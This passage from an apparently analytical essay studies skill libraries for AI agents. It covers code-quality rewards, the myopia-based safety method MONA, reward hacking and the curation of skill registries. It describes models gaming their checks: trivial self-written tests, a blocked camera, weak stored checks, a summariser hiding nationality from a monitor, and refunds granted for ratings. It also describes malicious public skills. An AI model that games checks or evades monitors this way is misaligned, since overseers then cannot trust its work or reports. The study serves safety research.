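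This formula can reward an empty program more than a working one. A correctly formatted program that does nothing and triggers no warnings earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, while a program that passes every test but has one fault of medium severity, with a weight of 2.5, earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3.5, or about 0.64. Qwen's higher correctness suggests that it didn't learn to do nothing, but Kadam's review includes cases in which models trained on a single automatic measure of quality did learn to write trivial code. Kadam also compared training methods with simply sampling several programs and keeping the best. Training was clearly better only on the warnings that the methods' own code checkers count. A judge that only reads the code has a similar weakness. The Qwen Team reports that models can raise their scores from such a judge by writing more code, and that a judge that operates the finished web page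 is harder to game.

### Other explanations for the same code

Models may have learned these habits from people. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) finds that the "smells" in model-written code, meaning signs of poor design, correlate highly with those in human code. In *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025), three models produced more smells after fine-tuning on a standard collection of Python code, but fewer after fine-tuning on a cleaned version. Since this was ordinary training on examples, a model's code can get worse without any reward for passing tests. Synthetic examples may add to the problem. In *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation* (2025), they tended to lower maintainability, while combinations of cleaning, selecting and refactoring the data raised it by about 6% to 10%.

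The large effect of the quality prompt on SlopCodeBench suggests that instructions explain another part. A request for the smallest possible change can also lead an agent to add one more case to a long function that a careful programmer would split. But in Kadam's tests on shorter programs, asking for quality increased the number of maintainability warnings for every model.

Current models do fairly well when the task itself is to write reusable code. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) scores a library by how correct and simple the programs are that other agents write with it. Claude Opus 5.5's libraries scored 4.9% above the established ones they were meant to match, but in 11 of 15 tasks agents had largely reproduced the established design. The agents that received the libraries underused them, mostly because the interfaces were rigid or awkward.

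Limited context also matters, because an agent can't reuse a function it hasn't found. In a large project it may read only the files that seem relevant, and on SlopCodeBench it also loses its reasons for earlier choices. Limited context can't be the whole explanation, since the agents in an earlier study reused fewer of their functions over time even with those functions listed in their instructions.

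Finally, most benchmarks don't include later work on the code a model writes. According to Kadam, the best system solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, but a developer who used that score to choose between two versions of a model would not learn which one writes better code. Poor structure could therefore persist through many rounds of training even if the training did not cause it.

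### An experiment that would decide it

To separate these explanations, a researcher could start several training runs from the same copy of a model. One run would reward only passing tests, a second would add a length penalty, and a third would also reward the success of later changes to the same code. A fourth would train on written solutions to the same tasks, without any reward, to show the effect of extra exposure to code. All the trained models and the original would then write programs for the same new problems, with the same prompt and context.

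A separate agent, the same one throughout, would have to extend those programs in ways their writers couldn't have foreseen. The experiment would measure how often it succeeded and how many tokens it used. The comparison should cover only programs that passed their first tests, on problems that every version of the model could solve, because a trained model will also solve harder problems, whose solutions are naturally more complicated. Each training run would need several repeats.

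If programs from the tests-only run were harder to extend than the original model's, and the run without rewards showed no such decline, the reward would be the likely cause. If they were no harder to extend, but the run that rewarded later changes produced programs easier to extend than either, training on outcomes would be failing to improve quality but not eroding it. A developer could build the reward for later changes from SlopCodeBench's chains of checkpoints, by scoring a whole chain as one episode and crediting the first version of a program for the changes that follow.

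## Does a lasting library undo the safety benefits of a short horizon?

Training that credits early work for later results can produce better tools and code, but it also gives an agent an incentive to influence what happens after the current task. A library that persists between tasks doesn't create that incentive by itself, but it can carry mistakes, unsafe code and bad advice into later tasks, even if training rewards the agent only for the current one.

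### Why a short horizon might make an agent safer

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the developer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent hacks that take several steps, in which an early step may earn little but lets a later one score well. If training gives the early step no credit for the later reward, that reward doesn't reinforce the early step.

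They make this precise with the idea of a control incentive, which an agent has over anything it could earn more reward by controlling directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent a control incentive over the current state and reward and all later ones. MONA limits the incentive to the current state, the current reward and an overseer's approval of the current step.

Per-task scoring puts the boundary further away, at the end of the task. An agent cleaning a sales file would still gain from influencing anything that affects that file's score, including a badly protected checker. But it would gain nothing from influencing next week's files or the checks run on them. Getting access to more accounts or stopping the developer from replacing it would bring reward only if it helped before the task ended.

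In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. When training credited the tests with the program's later reward, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, such as a set that all had the same answer. Its programs then did badly on better, unseen tests. Training with MONA produced better programs, although the recorded reward was lower.

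Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives a different reason to want myopia. Directly detecting whether a model is deceiving its overseers may be very hard, but verifying that it is myopic might be easier. By myopic, Hubinger means that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to a human's answer, and not by the output's consequences. Such a model would have no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of a later result.

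Hubinger was writing about models that learn to imitate a person who can consult the model, but one of the examples resembles an agent building a library. A non-myopic model might give simpler and less useful answers because they make the person consulting it easier to predict, which would make the model's own later tasks easier.

### The same credit for a good entry and a bad one

Training credits a useful tool across tasks in the same way that it credits making later tasks easier. In the notation used earlier, it adds $\gamma r_2$ to the first task's return, regardless of how the library $L_2$ raised $r_2$.

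Suppose the library can hold checks as well as functions, and the scoring software runs those checks on each new sales file. At first, the agent cleans 60% of files correctly, and exactly those files pass. It could raise the pass rate to 90% by storing a function that cleans 90% of files correctly, or by replacing the careful check with a weak one that misses swapped days and months, which would leave only 60% of files correct.

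| Change to the library | Next file passes | Next file is right | Added credit, $\gamma = 0$ | Added credit, $\gamma = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaning function | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.18 |
| Weak check | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.18 |

The added credit is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.6) in both cases. If training also penalised length, it would favour the weak check, which takes fewer tokens to write. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the incentive for both the weak check and the function. To reward only the function, a developer needs information that the later score doesn't contain, such as a person's review of the entry.

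The calculation also applies if $L_2$ stands for anything else that lasts, such as a shared folder or a customer's habits. An agent that persuaded the branches to leave difficult transactions out of their files would earn the same kind of credit. In SAGE and SkillRise, the agent carries over only its own functions or advice, so it has little opportunity to change the tasks themselves. An office agent with access to email and shared files would have many more opportunities to do so.

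Training a separate model to manage the library only moves this incentive to that model. SkillOS, for example, rewards a curator for the later success of a solver whose weights never change. Farquhar and colleagues tried a similar arrangement in a simulated loan office. One model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, a monitor penalised any mention of it, and a frozen model made the decision from the rewritten text. Because the historical decisions were biased, knowing the nationality raised the reward. When the rewriting model's reward depended on the frozen model's decisions, the rewriting model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. A curator could similarly learn to write skills that exploit a weakness in the solver or the checker, although Ouyang and colleagues' judge of skill quality might catch some of these skills.

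### How selection can bring the incentive back

An agent can also learn to invest for later when its own training objective has $\gamma = 0$. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a test for myopia based on the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the test, the agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

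| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1. It is an investment, like writing a reusable function, and it increases the total discounted reward if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. An agent trained with $\gamma = 0$ should defect, and Krueger and colleagues counted it as failing if it mostly cooperated.

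Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method passed. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The reward and the discount factor stayed the same, but many agents learned to cooperate, which counted as failing. Failures were more common in larger populations and when the outer loop acted more often.

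This is partly because the outer loop selects over a longer period than a single round. But agents sometimes cooperated even when selection happened after every round. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a higher reward when the outer loop compares agents. Q-learning, another standard method, can pick up the same correlation without an outer loop. It failed in 10 of 30 runs with $\gamma = 0$, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

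The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the game after every round. If an agent cooperates, the next agent in that copy gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer improves the first agent's standing. In most settings, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. But with ten agents and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

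Context swapping didn't work in a more complicated simulation, where a recommender's choice of news articles changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Swapping did little to limit this, probably because the copies had developed different audiences, so the best behaviour in one copy was no longer the best in another.

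Developers of skill libraries also run outer loops. For example, Wang and colleagues chose which version of SAGE's model to keep partly by its success on sets of three tasks. Picking one version from a single training run is much weaker selection than copying agents repeatedly, and the agents in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable number. These results therefore don't show that a language model would respond the same way. But a developer who wanted to keep the incentive within one task could test every version with the same fixed library. As with context swapping, no version would then benefit from what it had left for itself.

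### What training leaves open

A model may still develop a goal after training removes the incentive for it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model with a stable character could pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the safety case for agents with a discount factor of zero, likewise distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking. Training on one task at a time may or may not produce a model that plans only for the current task.

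The essay also describes how an agent that cares only about its present reward could still act for the future. Suppose pressing a button earns 1 point in the current episode and takes 10 from the next. A short-sighted agent should normally press it, but one that knows its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does may treat its own choice as evidence of what the predecessor did. It then expects 1 − 10 = −9 points if it presses, because the predecessor probably pressed too, and 0 if it refrains. An agent that opens a library written by earlier copies of itself is in a similar position and might leave useful entries because it expects that the earlier copies did.

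This is a thought experiment about an unusually reflective agent. A commenter on the essay argues that ordinary policy-gradient training would push against such reasoning if the training included situations of this kind. Verification is the harder problem, because Hubinger's proposal depends on checking how a model thinks, and nobody can check that by setting the discount factor to zero in the training code.

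### Errors that last without an incentive

Even a perfectly myopic agent can accidentally leave something harmful behind. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this with eight off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of 25 cases, an agent received two similar tasks in a row. The first was harmless, such as unpacking a file archive, and the agent could store the tool it made. The second might call for the same tool where security mattered, for example because the archive could have come from an attacker.

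On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, with a range from 56% to 76%. This total includes 34.5% of cases in which the stored tool had a weakness from the start and 31% in which the tool was safe but the agent applied it carelessly, for instance by leaving out a check. Nobody trained the models during the experiment, so rewards from the second task could not have encouraged them to make a bad tool in the first.

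The rates are rough, because one case is worth 4 percentage points for each model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, was also the judge. They also don't measure how often the same agents would have written unsafe code for the second task from scratch. One of five further cases shows more clearly how reuse can add risk. An agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records, where the tool missed ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The list may have been adequate for the customer data and become unsafe only when the agent reused the tool.

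Shao and colleagues also tested written advice, this time comparing agents with and without it. A coding agent summarised strategies from its earlier work over three rounds of programming tasks. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before those rounds, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context window. Instructing it to treat the stored material as reference and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

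Stored feedback can substitute for training. In a simulated customer service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent behaved safely until about round 60. Shortly before then, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that record entered its memory, the agent began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Its weights hadn't changed, so a developer who looked only at the training objective would not have found the cause. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the related concern that an ambitious goal might need to arise only once, by chance, if persistent memory or shared context then spreads it.

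Per-task scoring may make accidental errors more likely, because the agent gets no penalty when its function later corrupts another branch's file. Cross-task credit would count that failure against the agent's earlier work if the checker noticed it. Security holes often don't affect whether a task succeeds, so neither kind of scoring would reliably discourage them. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning new tools for weaknesses before storing them and having a model judge their safety again at each reuse, but they didn't test either step.

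### Whether a few more tasks make a difference

A defender of cross-task credit could reply that two or three similar tasks extend the horizon only slightly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* partly supports this for the most extreme risk, which is that a model motivated to maximize reward in its current episode takes control from people. The model could do this within one episode only if the episode contained enough actions. An episode spent constructing a single training environment is probably too short, while one that spans an entire deployment might be long enough. Chains of two to ten simulated tasks are much closer to the short end. But short chains wouldn't rule out collusion between episodes, which Redwood Research calls a serious concern.

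A single task can already take hundreds of steps, and ordinary training rewards the early ones for the final result. Extending this from one sales file to three adds little. Farquhar and colleagues would set the boundary at the largest step people can evaluate accurately, which in a long task would come well before the end. They also think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems.

Smaller hacks need far fewer steps. Farquhar and colleagues' two language-model experiments each had only two steps, matching the two tasks in a SAGE chain, and ordinary training produced hacking in both. The researchers designed these settings to make hacking possible, so the results don't show how often such opportunities would arise in practice. In a third experiment, an agent in a small grid world could block a camera to score twice. Longer horizons made this more likely, but they also tended to improve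 performance. The number of tasks in a chain may therefore matter less than whether work in one task can affect how the next is scored.

Rewards beyond the end of a fixed chain have no direct influence, which is an advantage over a discount factor that fades gradually. This cutoff is firm if the developer empties the library after each chain, as in SAGE. It would be weaker in a continuous stream where each task also received credit for the next one. The agent would be rewarded in the first task for preparing for the second, where training would have taught it to prepare for the third. Farquhar and colleagues expect such indirect effects to be hard to predict, though probably milder than those of optimising for the whole stream.

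The habit of investing could also spread beyond the chain. Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to care about results after the episode ends, even if the episodes are short. The little evidence on how such habits spread suggests otherwise. Wang and Xu taught a small model to wait, but the habit didn't carry over from simple games to numerical problems. A larger model trained on many kinds of task might generalise more widely.

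The published comparisons of SAGE, SkillRise and SkillOS measure how well agents complete tasks, so they don't show whether short chains encourage unwanted entries. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same chains, with and without cross-task credit, and give each agent the chance to store either a good function or a weak check. Reviewers would inspect the libraries without knowing which training had produced them. If weak checks became more common only with cross-task credit, that credit would be responsible. If they were equally common in both, the developer would need to screen new library entries better, and shortening the horizon wouldn't help.

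## Can people curate the library so that agents need not look ahead?

People could do the screening and also take over the planning for later tasks. Developers would then train and score agents on one task at a time, with $\gamma = 0$, and curators would decide which tools enter a registry, a shared library that agents can use but not change. A curator who knows that ten more branches will send sales files can have a function ready to clean them.

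### From proposal to removal

The curator may write the function, or may notice from agents' records that they keep writing similar scripts. An agent can also write the function without cross-task credit if the curator assigns it as a separate task. The success check would run the function on files from several branches that the agent hasn't seen, and the agent would earn its whole reward when that task ended. The curator looks ahead by choosing which function to assign. Agents could also propose functions left over from ordinary tasks, but per-task scoring gives them no reason to propose good ones.

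A reviewer then has to check that the tool does what its description says and nothing else. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) suggests asking what a skill's stated purpose is, whether its code and installation scripts match that purpose, whether it contains hidden instructions, and how much damage it could do. If the cleaning function opened a network connection, for example, the reviewer should ask why.

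*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from strictly tested submissions, each pairing a realistic task with skills for it. Software checked that a reference solution worked and that the skills didn't give away the answer, for instance by including a number specific to the task. Each submission that passed got at least one 30-minute review from a maintainer, and reviewers also ran agents with and without the skills. They accepted 87 of 400 submissions.

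Approval should cover only one version of a tool, because otherwise someone could get a harmless function approved and then replace its code. Agents would keep using the approved version until reviewers approved the next one, and the registry would keep old versions in case an update caused problems.

Jiang and colleagues include monitoring and retirement in a skill's life cycle. Agents can help by recording which tools they call and which calls fail. Curators can use these records freely to repair or remove tools, but the records must not affect the reward of the agent that wrote the tool. Using them to choose between versions of the agent could also bring back an incentive to invest for later, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

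### What curated skills add

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program on these tasks, with and without curated skills. The skills came from public repositories or the contributors' own experience, and the agents had to decide whether to open them. The average pass rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

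Li and colleagues also tested three of the combinations with an agent that wrote its own skills. The table gives pass rates, with the change from using no skills in brackets.

| Agent program and model | No skills | Curated skills | Self-generated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 61.2 (+18.2) | 34.9 (−8.1) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 66.5 (+19.7) | 35.5 (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 60.8 (+24.8) | 24.5 (−11.5) |

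Curated skills helped most where agents lacked specialist knowledge. One task was to use records of river flow to identify places at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the code to run it, they passed 68.5% of the time. Gains were smallest in mathematics and software engineering, at about 10 and 12 points.

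These averages are probably higher than an ordinary registry would achieve, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality. More skills didn't always help. Tasks with four or more gained 10 points, compared with 18 to 19 for tasks with up to three.

### Skills written before any attempt

The agents that wrote the skills had not attempted the task, so the losses from self-generated skills don't show that agents can't learn from experience. One agent received the task and a guide to writing skills, with the instruction "Do not solve the task directly." A fresh agent then attempted the task with the resulting skills. The first agent could inspect the files, but it had no failed attempt to explain or successful method to record. By contrast, Voyager and ASI stored procedures only after an agent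 had used them successfully.

Li and colleagues closely examined twelve of the attempts. In ten, all with Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, where writing and solving shared a workspace, writing the skill sometimes left the task unfinished. The skill in the clearest success was hardly reusable, since it listed the exact parts of a web page that the checker would examine. A few runs were missing from this condition, but they could account for at most 1 to 3 points of the losses.

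The size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the setup. Jiang and colleagues quote an earlier version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, in which self-generated skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points. Curated skills raised it by 16.2 points, close to the current average gain.

In *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 88 of 207 tasks without skills and 90 with skills it had written in advance. It solved 143 after revising the skills up to five times, using records of its attempts and feedback from the checker. But it revised each skill on the same task that counted towards the score and stopped at the first success, so some of the gain must come from having more attempts. Experience without good feedback may not be enough to produce useful skills, since scores in EvoClawBench fell slightly even when agents wrote skills after an attempt.

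### An optimizer with access to the answers

It is fairer to improve a skill on one version of a task and measure it on another. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 83 SkillsBench tasks. An agent made four attempts at the training version using different strategies, compared the successes with the failures, and revised the skill. A separate agent checked each revision for details that would fit only the training version. Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 56.8% with the resulting skills, 43.6% with human-curated skills and 29.9% with no skills.

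*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a method that also improves its own instructions for writing skills. An optimizer agent studies attempts at the training version, writes up to four revised skills in total, and has another agent review them. The table gives pass rates with GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, on the same 83 tasks.

| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Self-generated | 42.9 |
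| SkillEvolver | 54.5 |
| Human-curated | 56.4 |
| Skill∞, without improving its own instructions | 55.9 |
| Skill∞ | 60.7 |

The optimizer had much more information than the agents in the self-generated condition. It could read the records of attempts, the checker's scores, and the tests and reference solutions for the training tasks. In a task about exporting parts of a 3D scene, one test kept failing. The optimizer found the rule for grouping the parts by reading the code that generated the correct answers, and put that rule into a script. Agents had failed all five trials with the starting skill, and they passed all five after this change.

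The lead of 4.3 points shows that automatic search can produce very useful skills for a known kind of task with a reliable checker. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs such a checker. The lead doesn't show that an optimizer has better judgement than a person with the same information, because the people who wrote the curated skills worked independently of the benchmark, and the benchmark's reviewers rejected skills that gave away answers.

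Human-curated and optimized skills also seem to have different strengths. Human-curated skills did better in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science and finance, while optimized skills did better in software engineering, media and mathematics (92.0% against 40.0%). Each field has only 5 to 14 tasks, so these differences are only rough estimates. On 19 tasks that agents never passed with human-curated skills or without any skills, the optimized skills reached 30.5%.

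A registry could accept skills from both people and an optimizer. The optimizer can search for skills that help with other tasks while the developer still trains the working agents on one task at a time. But because the optimizer chooses revisions by their scores, a weak checker can cause it to choose bad ones. Tao and colleagues recommend reviewing optimized skills before use, checking both what they do and when agents will load them.

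### Finding a skill among 34,000

A good skill doesn't help an agent that doesn't open it. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (April 2026), Liu, Ji and colleagues tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks with a collection of 34,198 public skills. They had removed duplicates and badly formatted entries but had not tested whether the skills worked. The table gives Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate as its access to skills became more realistic.

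| What the agent has | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with instructions to load them all | 55.4 |
| Curated skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2 |
| Curated skills mixed with other search results | 43.5 |
| Search of the whole collection, including the curated skills | 40.1 |
| Search of the collection without the curated skills | 38.4 |
| No skills | 35.4 |

The gain shrank from 20 points to 3. Much of the loss came before the agent had to search for skills. Claude loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of runs when they were the only ones available, and in 31% when others were available too. When the collection contained no curated skills, two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse using its skills than using none.

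Curators can therefore help as much by keeping a list short as by checking what is on it. For example, a team that handles sales files could see five relevant skills instead of the whole registry. Agents can also do part of the curators' work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, Claude's pass rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when it searched the collection and adapted what it found to the task. Adapting a skill helps with the current task, so even a myopic objective rewards it.

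### Room to depart from the library

Agents sometimes need to go beyond the skills people supply. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), models wrote programs for simulated robots to do jobs such as plugging in a USB-C cable. The models received 30 general skills, plus others that experts had written for the particular jobs, and revised their programs twice after seeing the results. The table shows how much of each model's first program was new code, and how often its programs succeeded.

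| Model | New code | Success at first | Success after two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, very high effort | 24% | 45% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12% | 44% | 64% |
| Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra | 4–7% | 38–45% | 44–48% |

The models that ended with the best programs departed more from the supplied skills. Chen and colleagues conclude that expert skills limit weaker models but give stronger ones something to build on. This is a correlation across a few models, so it doesn't prove that writing new code caused the better results. The stronger models may have been better both at writing new code and at producing good programs.

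Still, a rule that agents may use only approved tools could hold back strong models. A more flexible rule would let an agent write any code its task needs, within the usual security limits, but keep that code after the task only if a curator approves it. The agent could then change a cleaning function to handle an unusual file without changing the version that other agents use.

### Approval in place of later results

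Curation alone leaves the agent with no incentive to offer good tools. MONA provides one by having an overseer judge how useful a step will be and adding that judgement to the reward for the step. Farquhar and colleagues write the reward as

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Because training ignores later results, any foresight comes from the overseer.

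For a tool, the overseer could be the person who reviews it. Suppose the reward falls by 1 point for every 15,000 tokens used. Writing the cleaning function while working on the first sales file takes 15,000 more tokens than correcting that file by hand, so it lowers the immediate reward by 1. A reviewer who expects the function to save 15,000 tokens on each of ten more files could approve it and award 10 points, leaving the agent with a net gain of 9. The agent keeps those points even if the ten files never arrive, and it earns nothing extra if the function saves twice as much as expected.

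In Farquhar and colleagues' grid-world experiment, Camera Dropbox, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. It can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original researchers' published data. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

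Blocking the camera is like storing a weak check for next week's files, because its reward comes only through a later score. An overseer who doesn't think the step is useful for the intended job gives it no approval, even without recognising it as cheating. In this experiment, however, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved correctly, which a person reviewing a tool doesn't have. When they added errors to the approval, they could still get good behaviour, but with larger errors the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job.

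Safety also depends on how the overseer judges each step. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest to approve only steps that fit the overseer's own plan for finishing the task. They expect that letting the overseer predict a step's value without seeing its results will often be better, since it gives the agent more freedom. Approving steps based on simulated results is riskier, and waiting for the real results amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

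This creates a difficulty for tools, because a reviewer needs to test them. If the test score directly determines the agent's reward, the agent gains from writing a function that works on the test files but fails on others. A developer could limit this by basing the reward on the reviewer's judgement before the tests, and using the tests only to decide whether the tool enters the registry.

The agent would still gain from impressing the reviewer, perhaps with a description that exaggerates what the function can do. MONA doesn't prevent such one-step tricks, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent argue for its action may encourage them. The agent would also get no credit for an excellent tool whose value the reviewer couldn't see.

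### The price of human judgement

The break-even count should include review time. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a 30-minute review adds $30 to the cost of a tool. Some of Hu and colleagues' rules saved about 14 cents per task, and at that rate it would take roughly 215 more tasks to cover the review. A tool used across a large company might reach that number quickly, but one used by a single small team might not. Every new version also needs at least a shorter review.

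Public registries are too large for people to review this carefully. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million skills across their sources, including some duplicates. Spending thirty minutes on each would take about a million hours. They gave these skills an average quality score of 6.2 out of 12, compared with 10.1 for those in the benchmark. They could download only 767,430 of the roughly 2 million, partly because many entries pointed to private or deleted repositories.

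Even careful curators can misjudge what agents need. On 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, curated skills lowered the average pass rate, by up to 7.4 points. In the cases that Li and colleagues examined, a skill often prescribed a correct but elaborate procedure when the agent already had a simpler one that worked. Experts may not know which steps agents already handle well. They may also miss small chores that agents repeat hundreds of times, because people no longer do them.

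Some entries are malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes an audit of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. An agent that installed 100 of the audited skills at random would have about a 15% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. The paper also describes a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill, which CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reported in June 2026. It tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps that looked harmless.

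Many other skills do things their descriptions omit. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) cites an audit of 49,943 OpenClaw skills that found widespread mismatches between descriptions and code, such as skills that opened files or contacted servers without declaring it. In another audit, of 263 risky skills, even simple utilities requested full control of the computer. A curator who reads only the descriptions would miss both problems.

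Many registries already automate part of the review by scanning for malware. But *After the Party* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's registry, warns that having a scanner doesn't show that its results are valid. A scanner can easily reject known threats, but it can't detect whether a date function will misread another branch's files. Stars and comments are weaker evidence than a record that someone reviewed the code.

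Replacing the person who gives approval is harder still. Heath trained small models to provide MONA's approval in Camera Dropbox. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The result doesn't show whether more training would make a learned reviewer work or bring the cheating back.

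If developers rewarded an automated reviewer for the later success of the tools it approves, it would have the same incentive to exploit weak checks as SkillOS's curator. They could instead reward it for matching an expert's verdict on each tool. That would keep the reviewer's horizon short, but people would still have to supply the verdicts, and the reviewer would also learn their blind spots.
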